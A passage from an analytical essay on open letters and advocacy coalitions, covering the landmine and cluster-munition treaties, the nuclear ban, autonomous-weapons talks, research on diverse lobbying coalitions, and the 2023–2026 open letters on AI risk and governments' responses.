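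### Fifteen retired officers

On 3 April 1996 the veterans' foundation ran a full-page open letter to President Clinton in the *New York Times*. Fifteen retired senior officers signed it, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, and David Jones, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They asked for a permanent and total international ban on producing, stockpiling, selling and using anti-personnel mines. They wrote that a ban would be humane and "militarily responsible".

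This was about as strong a test of whether surprising signatories can change policy as a campaign could arrange. The demand was precise, and the signers were experts from the military, the profession with the most reason to object. One of them, James Hollingsworth, had commanded American and South Korean troops near the North Korean border, where the Pentagon said it most needed mines.

Six weeks later Clinton announced a new policy. The United States would work for a worldwide ban and would stop using mines without a self-destruct device, except in Korea and for training. It would keep self-destructing mines until a ban took effect. The officers got perhaps half of what they had asked for. They can't take all the credit for that, because the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, John Shalikashvili, had ordered a review of the policy before their letter appeared. The letter may have made it safer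 for Clinton to go further than the Pentagon liked, but there is no direct proof that it did.

Serving officers had more influence. In July 1997 the Joint Chiefs and the regional commanders, sixteen four-star officers, wrote to the Senate to oppose a bill that would end American use of the mines. About 60 senators supported the bill. At Oslo, American negotiators asked for an exception for Korea, a delay, and permission to keep anti-tank weapons that scatter anti-personnel mines around themselves. The other governments refused, and on 17 September Clinton said that the United States would not sign.

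Kennedy met the Joint Chiefs' conditions in 1963 to get the test ban through the Senate. Clinton could not do the same, because the conditions would have had to go into a treaty that other countries were writing. The retired officers had shown that military opinion was divided, which made it politically easier for a president to defend a partial step, but not enough for him to defend overruling the people who would have to fight any future war in Korea.

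### What the treaty changed

The treaty took effect in March 1999, faster than any earlier major arms agreement. At its peak in 2025, it had 166 members and 31 countries were outside it, according to Landmine Monitor (2025). The campaign's monitors estimate that members have destroyed more than 55 million stored mines. More than fifty countries once made anti-personnel mines. By the early 2020s, about a dozen still did, and governments had nearly stopped trading them openly.

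The effect on casualties is harder to judge. Writers in the late 1990s often cited 24,000 to 26,000 victims a year, but those were estimates made when hardly anyone kept records. Landmine Monitor counts individual cases, and its annual total fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013. The fall is impressive, especially since reporting improved over the same period. However, some of it came from wars ending in places like Angola and Cambodia, and from clearance money that donors might have given anyway.

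Countries outside the treaty also changed their practices. Abramson (2026) notes in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that the United States made no new landmines, used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and paid more than anyone else for clearing them. It exported none of the banned kind until President Biden sent some to Ukraine in late 2024. This record is the best evidence that the stigma reached non-members, but it is not conclusive, because for most of those years American forces were fighting insurgents or attacking from the air and had little use for minefields. The restraint weakened as soon as a large land war began. In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy that lets commanders use self-destructing mines anywhere.

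### Five countries leave

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 changed how its neighbours saw mines. In 2023, dense Russian minefields did much to stop a Ukrainian counteroffensive, which made it hard to argue that mines were of little use to a defender.

In March 2025, ministers from Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Ottawa Treaty together, and Finland followed in April. Members must give six months' notice. The three Baltic states had left by the end of December 2025, and Finland left in January 2026. Poland was the last to leave, on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Finland, Lithuania and Poland also plan to make new mines. Abramson describes the five withdrawals as the most from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Before them, every EU country was a member, and so was every NATO country except the United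 States.

The treaty does not let a country withdraw in the middle of a war, so Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty instead. At their meeting in Geneva that December, which Ukraine did not attend, the members rejected this and affirmed that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation". They expressed only "regret" about the five countries that were leaving. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, called that response too weak.

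Landmine casualties have been rising. Global Issues' *Landmine casualties hit four-year high as treaty setbacks deepen* (2025) reports that Landmine Monitor recorded 6,279 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 2024. The monitor's 2026 edition puts the figure for 2025 at 6,929, the highest since 2020. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that 84 percent of the 2025 victims were civilians, and half of those civilians were children. Myanmar had 1,891 casualties, more than any other country for the third year running. Syria had 1,602, an increase of more than half, as people returned to their homes after the fall of the Assad government.

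The exits did not cause these casualties. None of the five departing countries had left the treaty before the last days of 2025, and most of the victims were in places where the fighting was unrelated to those countries. The report found new mine use by the armed forces of Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran, and by armed groups in a dozen other countries. Of the five governments whose forces used mines, only Ukraine's belongs to the treaty.

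The treaty still has 162 members, including Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga, which joined during the same period. Deminers cleared 163 square kilometres in 2025 and destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026).

Countries seem to stay in a ban that a major power has not joined until they expect to fight that power. Every country that left the landmine treaty borders Russia. The treaty required Finland to give up its mines whatever Russia did, and offered only a better reputation and a cleaner conscience in return, which in 2012 was enough for Finland to join.

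The threat from Russia does not fully explain why countries left the treaty, since Norway also borders Russia and decided to stay. Norway had hosted the negotiations and helped pay for mine clearance around the world, so it had more to lose by leaving.

It is not obvious that the campaigners should have waited for Russia. Waiting would most likely have meant no ban, and tens of millions more mines in storage. Russia did join the weaker 1996 rules, which every government could accept, but they have not noticeably restrained its use of mines in Ukraine. The treaty the campaigners got changed a great deal for a generation, though it was weakest where war was most likely.

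### Cluster munitions and nuclear weapons

The Nobel committee called the landmine campaign a possible model for others, and several groups took it at its word.

| Weapon | Official talks | Talks among willing states | Countries with the weapon that stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mines | Ended in May 1996 with limits but no ban | Ottawa, October 1996, to Oslo, September 1997 | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and others |
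| Cluster munitions | No agreement to negotiate a ban, November 2006 | Oslo, February 2007, to Dublin, May 2008 | United States, Russia, China, Israel and others |
| Nuclear weapons | No new treaty from the UN's disarmament conference since 1996 | New York, March to July 2017 | All nine nuclear-armed states |
| Autonomous weapons | Extended in November 2026 until 2028 | None so far | No treaty yet |

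The closest copy was the campaign against cluster munitions, which are bombs or shells that open in the air and scatter dozens or hundreds of smaller bombs. Many of the smaller bombs do not explode when they land, and they remain a danger much as landmines do. Israel fired huge numbers of cluster munitions into southern Lebanon in the last days of its 2006 war with Hezbollah, so there were recent victims when the official talks failed that November. Norway did what Canada had done for landmines and invited willing governments to agree on a treaty within two years.

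Britain wanted to keep some of its cluster munitions, but Prime Minister Gordon Brown overruled the defence ministry during the Dublin talks. Retired British commanders had written to *The Times* in support of a ban as the talks opened. A similar letter had won only a partial concession from Clinton, but Brown, unlike Clinton, did not have to worry about Korea, and most of Britain's European allies were also moving towards a ban.

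The cluster munitions treaty has about 110 members, far fewer than the landmine treaty. It lets them fight alongside countries that still use the weapons, a provision NATO countries insisted on. The stigma still affected at least one company outside the treaty. Textron, the last American manufacturer, stopped making cluster munitions in 2016, citing the political climate as well as falling orders. But the United States sent thousands of cluster shells to Ukraine from 2023, and in March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the treaty. Yusupov (2026), in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*, reports further threats of governments buying and spreading cluster munitions.

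The campaign for a nuclear ban used the landmine campaign's method against a weapon whose owners would not consider giving it up. IPPNW, the doctors' movement, started the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons in 2007. Its members organised conferences on what a nuclear explosion would do to people, took the question to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, and got a treaty. On 7 July 2017, 122 governments voted for the treaty and one, the Netherlands, voted against it. The campaign won that year's Nobel Peace Prize.

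No country with nuclear weapons has joined the treaty, and neither has any member of NATO. The governments that did join had no nuclear weapons to destroy, so the treaty has changed very little in practice. Supporters say that stigma comes first and disarmament later, and they can point to some banks and pension funds that no longer invest in companies that make nuclear weapons. So far there is no sign of disarmament, and Yusupov reports that the nuclear-armed states have been spending more on their arsenals.

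The sceptics' argument about military value is strongest when these campaigns are compared. Governments that thought landmines had little military value gave them up under pressure. Fewer gave up cluster munitions, which armies valued more, and none gave up nuclear weapons. The campaigns used similar methods and involved some of the same organisations, so it is hard to blame the campaigners for the difference.

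### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each one. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in 2013, and its first coordinator, Mary Wareham, had run the American landmine campaign. Governments started discussing these weapons in 2014, under the same 1980 convention they had used for the failed landmine talks.

In July 2015 more than a thousand AI researchers signed an open letter, as the retired officers had done. It came from the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the risks of powerful technology, and Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk also signed it. The signatories asked for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Their main argument was that these weapons would need no rare materials, so they would become cheap and spread to terrorists and dictators. They also said that most AI researchers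 did not want weapons to damage their field's reputation.

The letter got worldwide attention, but it is hard to trace any rule to it, partly because its wording was vague. Soldiers can agree on what a landmine is, but not on which weapons are offensive or how much human control is meaningful. Another letter in 2017, from 116 founders of robotics and AI companies, was vaguer still, asking governments to find a way to protect everyone from the dangers.

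In 2018 researchers and companies pledged not to help develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons, a promise about their own conduct like the one the Göttingen physicists made in 1957. Google DeepMind and its head, Demis Hassabis, both signed. In February 2025 Google dropped its broader promise not to build AI for weapons, in an announcement Hassabis co-wrote. This did not strictly break the 2018 pledge, which covered only lethal autonomous weapons, but it suggests that a voluntary promise does little to restrain a company once its rivals are selling to armies.

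By 2026 many governments supported the campaign. In one General Assembly vote, 163 states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons (Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*), and in September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines the weapons (Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026)). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted treaty negotiations to start before the end of the year. Seven countries, none of them a great power, formally proposed them at a conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama.

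Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the need for consensus weakened the proposal. Most governments began the week in favour of negotiating a binding protocol. By Friday this had become a "framework protocol", a term nobody could quite explain, and then an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At 2 a.m. on Saturday the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both, and they were gone by 3:30. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports the same outcome. Experts will "elaborate" a text in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide whether it should be binding.

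Russia argues that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, and the United States prefers voluntary standards. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a significant step forward, since the rules made a treaty mandate impossible. Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes a less optimistic Brazilian ambassador, who said, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy."

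The obvious next step for supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons is to negotiate it outside the official talks, as Canada did with landmines. Stop Killer Robots counts 98 governments that support a binding agreement or are open to one, nearly twice as many as signed the Ottawa declaration. But the official landmine talks had finished and clearly failed by May 1996, whereas in 2026 the talks on autonomous weapons have two more years to run, so a government that does not want to offend the United States can say it is waiting for the result.

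The campaign also lacks most of what made landmines easy to stigmatise. An amputee in Phnom Penh could show visitors what a mine had done. Activists say drones have already picked their own targets in a few cases, but it is hard to prove afterwards whether a person or a program made the decision, and the same drone may be able to work either way. The weapons' military value is also rising, which works against the campaign. Hegseth has called drones the biggest battlefield innovation in a generation. Most still have human operators, but armies want autonomy because it keeps a drone working when the enemy jams its radio link.

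In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought willing governments were increasingly prepared to set up separate talks, but expected this to depend on what the experts produce by 2028. A treaty from such talks could stop some countries from buying autonomous weapons and some companies from selling them, even without the United States and Russia. It would give Finland or Poland no more protection than the landmine treaty did, and they would probably be slow to sign.

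## What studies of lobbying coalitions have measured, 2012–2026

The retired officers' letters on landmines and cluster munitions are only two cases, too few to show how much an unexpected signature helps. Political scientists have studied the question using hundreds of regulations and thousands of bills. In most of these studies, coalitions of dissimilar groups do somewhat better than coalitions of similar ones. But the gain is small in the largest study, and some of it probably arises because certain measures would have appealed to many kinds of people anyway.

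### Why an unlikely ally should persuade more

Bayes' rule is a formula for how far new evidence should shift a belief. Evidence supports a belief only if it is more likely when the belief is true than when it is false.

A hypothetical lawmaker thinks a measure has a 30 percent chance of deserving support, meaning that 30 of every 100 measures like it do. One of the sponsor's usual allies endorses 90 percent of deserving measures and 80 percent of undeserving ones. This ally will endorse 27 of the 30 deserving measures and 56 of the 70 undeserving ones, so the endorsement raises the lawmaker's estimate only to 27 in 83, or about 33 percent.

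An unlikely ally, who normally opposes the sponsor, endorses deserving measures with probability 0.5 and undeserving ones with probability 0.1. Of 30 deserving measures and 70 undeserving ones, this ally would on average endorse 15 and 7. The estimated chance that an endorsed measure is deserving therefore rises to 15 in 22, or about 68 percent.

| What the lawmaker learns | Probability if the measure deserves support | Probability if it does not | New estimate |
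|---|---|---|---|
| The usual ally endorses | 0.9 | 0.8 | 33% |
| The usual ally refuses | 0.1 | 0.2 | 18% |
| One particular unlikely ally endorses | 0.5 | 0.1 | 68% |
| At least one of twenty unlikely allies endorses | Almost 1 | 0.88 | 33% |
| Exactly one of the twenty endorses | 0.00002 | 0.27 | Below 0.01% |

The political scientist Randall Calvert formalized this argument in 1985, showing why a biased adviser can be especially useful when the advice goes against the bias.

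The advantage disappears if the organisers can ask many unlikely allies to sign. Suppose they ask twenty, who decide independently, and the lawmaker learns only that at least one signed. At least one will almost certainly sign a good measure, but there is also an 88 percent chance that at least one will sign a bad one. The lawmaker's estimate that the measure is good falls to about 33 percent, no better than after an endorsement from the usual ally. If the lawmaker also learned that the other nineteen had refused, the estimate would drop almost to zero, because about ten of the twenty would be expected to sign a good measure.

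Campaigns seldom publish refusals to sign, so one surprising name on a long list is weak evidence. To judge the 1996 letter from fifteen retired officers, Clinton would have needed to know roughly how many others had declined to sign it.

Signers also influence one another. If two unlikely allies decided separately to sign, the estimate would rise to 91 percent, but if the second signed only because the first did, the estimate would stay at 68 percent.

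Real lawmakers don't have these probabilities and may not reason this way. *Lobbying Influence and Agenda Setting in Congress* (2013) proposes that legislators and their staff save effort by judging a coalition's credibility instead of the content of its claims. An odd pair of allies might impress someone in a hurry, who doesn't wonder how many people the organisers had to ask to join.

### Coalitions that lobby federal agencies

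American agencies must publish a draft of most new regulations, take public comments, and explain in the final version how they responded. This gives researchers a written record to use.

Nelson and Yackee (2012) surveyed groups that had lobbied on federal agency rules. Coalitions had more influence when they showed agreement on a position and had members who could supply technical information. Surveys like this rely on lobbyists' descriptions of their own alliances, which some will misremember or exaggerate.

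Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 regulations that the president's Office of Management and Budget had reviewed. They expected lobbying to work best when different groups agreed. They found that lobbying was associated with changes to the rules, even when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. This suggests that an industry has little need for unlikely allies when nobody lobbies against it.

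*Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar, 2021) is the most direct test of whether diverse coalitions have more influence. It covers nearly 350 rules that agencies proposed between 2005 and 2015. Coalitions of different types of organisation, such as a company and a civil liberties group, had more influence than coalitions of one type. Coalitions that crossed party lines had no such advantage, nor did business-dominated coalitions.

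Dwidar explained the method in an interview, the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019). Groups often propose exact wording, and agencies often copy it, so Dwidar used plagiarism-detection software to find phrases that a coalition's comment shared with the final rule. Because the comments might have been merely quoting the agency's own draft, Dwidar removed such quotations by hand from about 225 comments. The scores before and after this removal correlated at about 0.92.

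Even with that careful check, shared wording is an imperfect measure of influence. An agency can copy a harmless definition from a comment and reject the request that mattered, or a coalition can ask for something the agency already planned to do. The result on bipartisanship also rests on little evidence, because few of the coalitions included both Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning groups. Most consisted of nonpartisan groups, sometimes with partners from one side. Bipartisan support is also less useful to an agency than to a senator who needs 60 votes.

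In the 2019 interview, Dwidar reported no advantage for richer coalitions, but in the published article, better-resourced coalitions had more influence. This apparent change suggests that the estimate is sensitive to how the researcher sets up the analysis.

Dwidar later followed more than 20,000 organisations and 1,700 coalitions campaigning for social, racial and economic justice. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Power to the Partners*, the only coalitions that regularly succeeded had members with different backgrounds and specialties, and were organised in ways that helped those members learn from one another and adapt. In earlier work on advocacy for people disadvantaged in more than one way, joining a coalition was not by itself associated with influence.

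### Coalitions that lobby legislatures

Robin Phinney's book *Strange Bedfellows* is a close study of one law, the American welfare reform of 1996. During the debate over the law, unlikely allies opposed a House Republican proposal to deny extra benefits to mothers who had another child while on welfare. Anti-abortion groups feared that it would lead to more abortions, and liberal groups wanted to protect the benefits. The Senate removed the provision in September 1995, and the final law left the choice to the states.

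The same law ended the federal guarantee of cash aid to poor families, a guarantee that advocates for the poor had tried to save. The unusual alliance may well have won that clause, but the allies were not united on the bill as a whole. We also cannot tell from one case how often such alliances fail.

Geoffrey Lorenz studied a much larger sample of more than 4,700 bills introduced in Congress between 2005 and 2014. Most bills die in committee, because committees have time for only a few and their chairs prefer to spend it on bills that could pass. In LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, Lorenz argues that chairs see support from many different industries and causes as a sign that a bill can survive the later stages. Committees did take up bills with diverse support more often. Other things being equal, bills backed by large coalitions did worse than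 those backed by small ones, and campaign contributions made practically no difference. Diversity mattered more under divided government, when chairs have the most reason to worry about a bill's prospects.

Lorenz gives two Republican bills from 2017 as examples. The health care bill's opponents were more diverse than its supporters, and it failed. The tax bill had more opponents than supporters, but its supporters were more diverse, and it passed. These examples are less convincing than the statistics. Republicans controlled both chambers and agreed far more about cutting taxes than about health insurance, which would explain both results even if lobbying had no effect.

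The data come from MapLight, an organisation that recorded groups' public positions, and cover only about a fifth of the bills introduced in the period. MapLight tended to choose prominent bills, so the results may not hold for obscure ones.

California keeps more complete records. Legislative staff there write an analysis of each bill at every main stage and list the organisations that sent letters for or against it. A 2026 study used more than 250,000 of these analyses, covering 33,176 bills from 1997 to 2018. It measured a coalition's diversity by sorting its organisations into types, squaring each type's share of the coalition, adding up the squares and subtracting the total from 1. A coalition of only unions scores 0, one that is half unions and half businesses scores 0.5, and an even mix of five types scores 0.8.

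Bills with larger and more diverse support were more likely to pass both chambers. Each supporter above the average raised the odds of passage by 1 to 3 percent, and a full point of diversity, the whole range of the scale, raised them by about 20 to 25 percent. For a bill with a two-in-three chance of passing, a 25 percent increase moves the odds from 2 to 1 to 2.5 to 1, which is a chance of about 71 percent. The full range of diversity therefore adds only about 4 or 5 percentage points to such a bill's chance of passing.

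Coalitions that were both very large and very diverse gained less than the separate effects of size and diversity would suggest. The study was mainly about organisations representing racial minorities. For bills those organisations supported, diversity clearly helped only when the coalition was small. For other bills, the estimated effect of diversity was close to zero whatever the coalition's size.

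In the quarter of cases where the supporters had most often taken the same side before, diversity still helped, and the penalty for being both large and diverse mostly disappeared. The study's example is a pair of police reform bills from the 2019–2020 session. One had 66 supporting organisations of six types and failed, while the other had more than 200 of eight types and passed. An Asian American civil rights group had previously sided 27 times with its union partner on the successful bill, but only 13 times with its partner on the failed one.

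The comparison is weak evidence, because major police organisations dropped their opposition to the successful bill after its sponsors softened it. Still, the statistical result is plausible and matters for open letters, whose signatories have often never worked together and may never do so again.

### When diversity hurts

Junk's study of 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom is the main evidence that a mixed coalition can do worse than a uniform one. Mixed coalitions did worse on issues that few lobbyists were working on.

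Junk's explanation is that mixed coalitions take more effort to run. On a crowded issue, policymakers worry about trouble from whoever they leave out, so they value broad support more. Members also face competitors there, which gives them a reason to settle their differences. On a quiet issue, running the coalition takes the same effort but brings less benefit.

With 122 coalitions across 50 issues, a typical issue had only two or three, so a few unusual cases could have affected the results. Salience here means attention from lobbyists rather than from the public. A subject can be widely covered in the news while hardly anyone lobbies on the particular bill about it.

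Dwidar found that coalitions had more influence on agency rules when fewer groups were paying attention. This result and Junk's could both be true despite their apparent conflict, because Dwidar examined when coalitions in general do well, while Junk examined when mixed coalitions do better than uniform ones. Coalitions of any kind may win most easily on issues that get little attention, even if adding an unlikely partner helps least on those issues.

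### The advantage of the existing policy

Whether a coalition wants to change policy usually matters more than how diverse it is. *Lobbying and policy change* (Baumgartner, Berry, Hojnacki and colleagues, 2009) examined 98 issues in Washington and found that 60 percent of lobbying campaigns failed to change policy. Alliances of unlike groups were common, according to a Cato Institute review, so they can hardly guarantee success.

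Money also had little relation to the results, for single groups or whole coalitions, but this doesn't show that money has no influence. Existing policy reflects earlier fights, many of which the richer side won, and a company that likes the current law can spend heavily just to keep it. Rich groups may also influence which issues come up at all, which a study that starts with issues already under debate would miss.

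An ally inside the government seems to help a coalition. Mahoney and Baumgartner (2015) found that coalitions working with government officials were likely to succeed in Congress. This fits the nuclear test ban, where the citizens' committee had the president on its side. But officials may choose to work with coalitions that look likely to win.

### How solid the research is

Estimates of the share of American lobbying groups that work in coalitions range from 7 percent to 90 percent, depending on how researchers define a coalition. Lorenz and the California study count all the groups on the same side of a bill as a coalition, even if the groups have never spoken to each other. Their results are therefore about breadth of support, which a declaration can also show, and are little evidence of the value of working together.

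Pritoni, Bitonti and Montalbano (2025), in *Lobbying coalitions and their determinants*, reviewed 80 articles published between 1985 and 2023. They call the findings on whether coalitions increase influence "contradictory", since some prominent studies find that groups do better in coalitions and others find they do worse. Of the 80 articles, 59 defined a coalition as groups that actually cooperated in some way, 12 as everyone on the same side, and 6 as a formal organisation. Pritoni and colleagues think that studies with different definitions cannot be compared directly.

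The review's closer analysis covers 16 articles on why groups form coalitions. Together, these articles tested 77 hypotheses and found support for 57. The review did not combine the estimates of influence into one figure, and it left out books, including those by Phinney and by Baumgartner and colleagues.

Its findings about why coalitions form help explain the contradictions. Weaker groups often joined coalitions to make up for what they lacked, although some studies found that stronger groups were more likely to join. Groups also formed more coalitions on prominent, bitterly contested issues. If the groups that join are weak and have hard tasks, coalitions will seem to achieve less than they do.

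Other kinds of selection also make mixed coalitions look more effective than they are. De Bruycker and Beyers found that such coalitions tend to form against proposals, where winning is easier. A sensible, moderate bill also attracts support from many sides, and would probably have passed without any coalition. Statistical controls for party, topic and sponsor reduce this problem, but no control variable measures how reasonable a bill is.

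Nobody knows which of these biases is larger. My best guess is that a mixed coalition has a real but modest effect on ordinary legislation, and that its members' history of working together matters about as much as how different they are.

### Experiments on legislators and voters

Experiments avoid the selection problem by randomly assigning who receives a message. Bergan (2009) worked with advocacy groups that e-mailed a random selection of New Hampshire legislators about a smoking bill, and found a substantial effect on their votes. Bergan and Cole (2015) arranged for constituents to call some Michigan legislators about an anti-bullying bill, and those legislators were about 12 percentage points more likely to support it.

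Other experiments found no effect. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer reported null results from four field experiments on lobbying in two state legislatures. Kalla and Porter (2021) invited 2,346 American legislators to look up their constituents' opinions on various policies. Only 11 percent did so, and they were no better afterwards at judging those opinions. This makes it seem less likely that a petition or a poll will correct a politician's beliefs about public opinion.

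The two successful campaigns involved fairly low-profile bills and direct requests, so they are weak evidence about open letters on major issues. These experiments also tested whether hearing from someone made a difference, without testing whether it mattered that the person was an unlikely ally.

Experiments on voters address that question more directly. Berinsky (2017) tested ways of correcting the false rumour that Barack Obama's health care reform would set up "death panels". As the Bayes example predicts, a correction worked best when it came from a Republican politician, who had a political interest in letting the rumour spread.

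An endorsement can also drive people away. Nicholson (2012) found that people turned against a policy when they learned that the other party's leader supported it, while support from their own party's leader did little to persuade them. A list of signers from both parties therefore includes some whom each reader trusts and others whom they dislike. Harbridge, Malhotra and Harrison (2014) found that partisans were about as satisfied with a bill their own party had passed alone as with one that had support from both parties. Voters may therefore not reward cooperation even if they say they like it.

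In an experiment by Margetts and colleagues (2011), people were more likely to sign an online petition if they saw that more than a million others had signed, while smaller numbers made little difference. This effect helps petitions that are already huge attract more signers, but the experiment does not show that officials respond to them.

A survey of a whole profession may persuade people better than an open letter, because a letter's readers don't know how many others refused to sign. Bartoš and colleagues (2022) surveyed 9,650 Czech doctors and found that 90 percent trusted the COVID-19 vaccines, while the public commonly guessed 50 percent. Telling randomly chosen members of the public the true figure raised vaccination among them by about 4 percentage points, and the effect lasted for months. However, deciding whether to get a free vaccine is much simpler than deciding whether to pass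 a law.

### Banning what a powerful new industry sells

Most of the bills and rules in these studies would have changed how an industry operated without stopping its main business. Owners have reason to spend far more fighting a law that could close their company than fighting a labelling rule. The finding that money barely predicts success comes from ordinary disputes, so it may not hold at that level of spending.

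A threatened industry can also recruit unlikely allies. Supporters of cloning research, for example, enlisted patients, universities and a former first lady. A study that measures diversity only among a bill's supporters would miss diversity among its opponents. Even when researchers measure both sides, a diverse coalition against a ban could cancel out the effect of a diverse coalition for it.

The advantage of existing policy is harder to apply to a new industry. Where no rule exists, a deadlock lets companies keep growing, and each year they have more workers, customers and investors who would object to a ban. But a new industry has had less time to shape the law in its favour, so its position may be less secure than an old one's. *Lobbying and policy change* found that policy seldom changed, but usually changed a lot when it did. These results suggest that most attempts to get a ban will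 fail, but they give no firm reason to rule one out.

Unlikely allies may also be getting harder to find. In *Counterproductive interest group polarization*, an interview with Grossmann (2025), the political scientist Jesse Crosson described American interest groups taking positions outside their expertise to support their party's other allies. If an environmental group has to consider what its party's unions and civil rights groups think, it will find it harder to sign something with conservatives. Lawmakers might then value such a surprising alliance more, but we can't tell from Lorenz's and Dwidar's data, which end in 2014 and 2015.

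A ban on a technology made in several countries would also need the cooperation of governments these lobbyists can't reach. Of the 80 articles in Pritoni and colleagues' review, 41 covered the United States and 25 the European Union, and China is not among the countries they list. The main studies also stop when a committee takes up a bill, a legislature passes it or an agency publishes a rule. They don't follow the rule for another ten years to see whether anyone obeyed it or the next government repealed it.

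## Open letters on AI risk, 2023–2026

Unlike the supporters of most bills in those studies, some campaigners on advanced AI want to halt the leading companies' main business, at least temporarily. Since March 2023 they have relied heavily on open letters. No letter has produced a pause. The two letters from 2023 probably helped turn governments' attention to the most extreme risks, though ChatGPT had already made some government action likely. Two companies held back part of their own work in 2026, but a security breach is a better explanation for that than any letter.

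| Date | Declaration | What the signers wanted | From whom | Signers from the top of AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause Giant AI Experiments | Six months without training anything stronger than GPT-4 | AI laboratories, or governments if the laboratories refused | Elon Musk, who was setting up xAI |
| May 2023 | Statement on AI Risk | Priority for the risk of extinction | Nobody in particular | The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
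| September 2025 | Global Call for AI Red Lines | An enforceable agreement on what AI must never do, by the end of 2026 | Governments | An OpenAI co-founder |
| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | A prohibition, with conditions for lifting it | Nobody in particular | None at the launch |
| July 2026 | Economists' statement | Preparation for economic upheaval | Policymakers in general | An Anthropic co-founder |
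| July 2026 | Pacing the Frontier | Work on tools for slowing AI development | The US government | The head of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist |

### The two letters of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons, published its call for a six-month pause. More than 30,000 people signed it (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*). The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook.

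The letter's demand was more specific than most, but there was no agreed measure of how powerful a model was, and outsiders could not see what the laboratories were training. No leading laboratory announced a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told senators in May that the company was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, but the letter does not seem to have been the reason. Google said the same month that it was training Gemini, its rival to GPT-4. Musk had registered xAI shortly before the letter came out, and the company released its first chatbot in November.

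Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, did not sign the pause letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that a pause "made little sense back then" because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compares studying the weak models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair objection to pausing for research, but a weaker one to pausing so that governments could set up inspections, which would have been useful however weak the models were.

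On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of the field, signed it weeks after leaving Google to speak more freely. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also signed. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, an online guide, notes that company leaders supported this statement, which proposed no restrictions, but, apart from Musk, did not sign the pause letter.

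It is surprising for company heads to say that their own product might kill everyone, and a surprising endorsement is normally good evidence. This one is weaker evidence because they gave up little by signing and could carry on building. Some critics also thought the warning made the product sound impressive, which would give company heads a reason to sign whether or not the warning was true.

### What governments did next

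Governments took several steps on AI between July and early November 2023. Bengio and Russell testified to the Senate in July, alongside Amodei. On 30 October, President Biden signed an executive order that required companies training the largest models to report to the government and share their safety test results. That week, at Bletchley Park in England, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute to test such models.

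The letters cannot have caused all of this, because some of it began before they were published. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and by December 2022 EU governments had agreed on draft provisions for general-purpose AI. The White House published a blueprint for an AI bill of rights in October 2022. Britain announced a taskforce on large AI models in March 2023, before the pause letter, and in April gave it £100 million, largely to build up the country's own AI capability. That taskforce later became the safety institute.

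The letters more plausibly influenced what these bodies worked on. In April 2023 a dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act replied publicly to the pause letter. They found parts of it alarmist but shared some of its concerns. They promised rules for powerful general-purpose models and asked Biden and the president of the European Commission to call a world summit. This is close to direct evidence of influence, because the politicians writing the law named the letter as a reason for urgency. Still, they had already been arguing about ChatGPT for months.

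The British case is less clear because the government was already discussing extreme risks from AI before the extinction statement came out. On 24 May 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who had not yet signed the statement, and the government's account of the meeting mentioned "existential threats". The statement came out six days later, and Sunak announced the summit eight days after that, on 7 June. The taskforce's main purpose also shifted to safety between April and June. Sunak quoted the statement in a speech that October, as the Commission's president had in September, but politicians often quote experts who support what they are already doing.

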